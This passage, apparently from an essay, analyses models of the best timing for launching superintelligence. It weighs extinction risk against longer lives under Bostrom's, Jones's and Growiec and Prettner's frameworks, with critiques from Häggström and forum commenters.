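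### The "full cup" view

On the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. A launch then offers old people less and threatens young people more, since the young could lose years they would probably have had anyway. The young also become the worse-off group, because they have not yet had their 70 years. Bostrom accepts that this would make the best launch date significantly later.

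The effect can be very large. For a 35-year-old whose yearly death rate is 0.1% and doubles every eight years, the break-even risk for a launch that only lengthens life is about 97% if every year counts equally. It falls to about 5% if years after 70 count for nothing, since this person can already expect to live through most of the years before 70. Doubling the quality of life as well would raise it to 52%, so someone who gives no weight to years after 70 could still accept a substantial risk for a better life.

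Bostrom suspects that people hold the view because old age now often brings illness and loneliness. He adds that in the study of hospital patients over 80, people making decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up time for better health, and that patients still alive a year later were even less willing. He also distinguishes the full cup from the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which gives priority to people who would otherwise miss a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but the cup would still be full at 70.

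His reply is convincing against the claim that healthy years lose their value at a particular age, but less so against the milder claim that letting someone reach 70 matters more than letting someone else go from 500 to 570. A planner who believes the milder claim can represent it with diminishing returns to total lifespan, without any cut-off at 70.

### One catastrophe or many separate deaths

If each of eight billion people faced a separate 10% risk of death, about 800 million would die and more than seven billion would survive. A launch with a 10% risk of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths, but it would most likely kill nobody and might leave no survivors. A planner who simply adds up everyone's expected years treats the two as equal.

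A footnote in Bostrom's paper allows the adoption risk to stand for the expected share of people killed. One reader of the forum edition concluded that, in the simplest model, a 97% risk of killing everyone is as good as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. The reader thought that almost everyone would find the second plan horrible, yet the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the 3% who survive the second could rebuild.

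Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only where life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to proceed, even if the numbers match. The reader's plan would also leave people with radically unequal lives, even if a fair lottery chose the survivors, and some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

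The point about equality is sound, but the shared catastrophe is more equal only because nobody would survive to be better off than anyone else. Someone who cares about both equality and survival has to weigh one against the other. The reader's challenge also applies to the later models, in which launching is still the best choice at substantial risks. Discounting and diminishing returns change how much each person has at stake, but neither accounts for what is lost when everyone dies together.

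### People who do not yet exist

Most of the loss from a shared catastrophe would fall on people not yet born, and Bostrom's model gives their lives no weight. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström finds this especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. Bostrom states the restriction openly, but Häggström calls that statement a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless policies as mere results of a calculation. Häggström insists that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

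Häggström also objects that the model includes people's well-being but leaves out most of their other preferences. Many people alive today care what happens after they die. Bostrom argues that concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points out that this argument covers only people already alive.

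A commenter on Bostrom's forum edition went further and compared the restriction to planning for someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid dying. The commenter argued that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. The objection holds because the model rules out only the slimmest chances. In the model, a gamble that offers 1,400 years of life instead of 40 is worth taking if its chance of success is at least 2.9%.

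Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this standpoint as the whole truth. He sees it as one view in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision, and thinks it is worth working out what each implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. His critic agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert et al. in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly.

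Even a modest concern for the future can delay the best launch date by years. One reader recalculated Bostrom's undiscounted model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. By the same formula, the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to about 6%.

That calculation fixes the sacrifice in advance. A planner can instead decide how much humanity's survival is worth to each person now alive, compared with their own 1,400 years, and count that value as lost if the launch fails. The next table uses this approach with a starting risk of 50%, 10% progress, no discounting, and no other danger of extinction.

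| Value of humanity's survival, relative to one's own 1,400 years | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| A tenth as much | 10.3 years | 16.9% |
| As much | 17 years | 8.3% |
| Ten times as much | 39 years | 0.8% |

Someone who gives the future only a little weight can therefore use Bostrom's dates with small changes, but the dates don't apply for someone who thinks humanity's survival matters far more than their own long life. Whether only existing people count affects the dates more than any choice of curvature within the range Bostrom considers.

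Häggström's last objection is about who decides. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He calls Bostrom's silence on this elitist. When a commenter complained that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's preferences, Bostrom replied that one can study what different choices would do for people without settling who should make them. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but surgeons need consent even when they know what is best for the patient, so a favourable calculation would not by itself justify a launch.

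### Diminishing returns to consumption

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, finds much lower acceptable risks, also using a planner who adds up individual welfare. His curvature measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Added years of life do not lose value as they accumulate in his model, although the planner discounts the future. His curvature values of 1, 2 and 3 are therefore not comparable with Bostrom's 0.26. A curvature of 1 or more over remaining lifespan would rule out any risk of immediate death, whereas over consumption it only makes extra wealth less worth risking death for.

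In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, and each year carries a 1% risk of extinction. The planner should stop when a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is worth more than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is ten. Jones puts the value of a year at about $250,000 in the United States, or six times average consumption, and it rises as people grow richer. With a curvature of 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a curvature of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%, and with a curvature of 3, after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to five, which is already below the value of a year of life, so the planner shouldn't start. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so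 how much the stopping time changes with the assumptions matters more than the specific stopping times.

His second model is closer to a launch, because the planner chooses once between adopting AI, with an immediate risk of extinction, and never adopting it. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept, with and without a medical benefit that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

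| Curvature over consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption is worth little, because the well-being a person gets from a year of life can rise at most a sixth above its present level in the United States. In the terms used for Bostrom's model, that is a quality ratio of at most 1.17. Longer life is different because, as Jones puts it, falls in mortality are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. The discounted break-even formula gives nearly the same result as Jones's model. At Jones's effective discount rate of 1%, halving the death rate alone justifies a risk of 25%.

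Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than it seems from their figures. Both accept large risks if success greatly lengthens life. Jones's low figures apply when AI makes people richer without making them live longer, and they are a reason to doubt any quality ratio of 2 or 10 that is based only on wealth.

Jones's planner also counts people as they are born, which can raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if mortality halves, because future people would live longer too and, in this model, there would be more of them. But the planner can only choose between now and never. If waiting could make AI safer, future generations could have the same longer lives later, without the 91% risk of never existing. Jones acknowledges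 that delay may be best while safety is improving. He also notes that his planner treats the death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people would want more caution about extinction.

### When the threat of extinction makes people impatient

If the planner adds up selfish preferences, a greater danger of extinction can make the group less careful. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person discounts for extinction just as they do for their own death. In a population of constant size, someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts only for the risk of extinction, because children replace those who die but cannot offset extinction.

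Suppose the ordinary death rate is 2.5% a year, and people raise their estimate of the yearly extinction risk from 0.1% to 1%. A selfish person then values a benefit 50 years away at 17% of its full value instead of 27%. Someone who cares about their descendants values it at 61% instead of 95%. Both valuations fall by about 36%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that recognising the danger weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it, unless people believe that a particular measure will work.

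That exception is broad, since few people would pay for a measure they expected to fail. The paradox also depends on how the measure reduces risk. It holds for measures that remove a fixed amount of risk, but in the example above it reverses for those that remove a fixed share. For the selfish person, removing 0.01 percentage points of yearly extinction risk adds 54 days of life expectancy when the risk is 0.1%, but only 30 days when it is 1%. Removing a tenth of the risk adds the same 54 days when the risk is 0.1%, but about ten months when it is 1%.

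In the timing model, a selfish population that fears extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic would accept a greater risk of extinction from superintelligence, especially if it expected superintelligence to remove those dangers. If such dangers add one percentage point to the yearly death rate, the stopping risk for someone with 40 years left rises from 24.7% to 29.1% when a successful launch would remove them, but only to 26.2% when they would continue.
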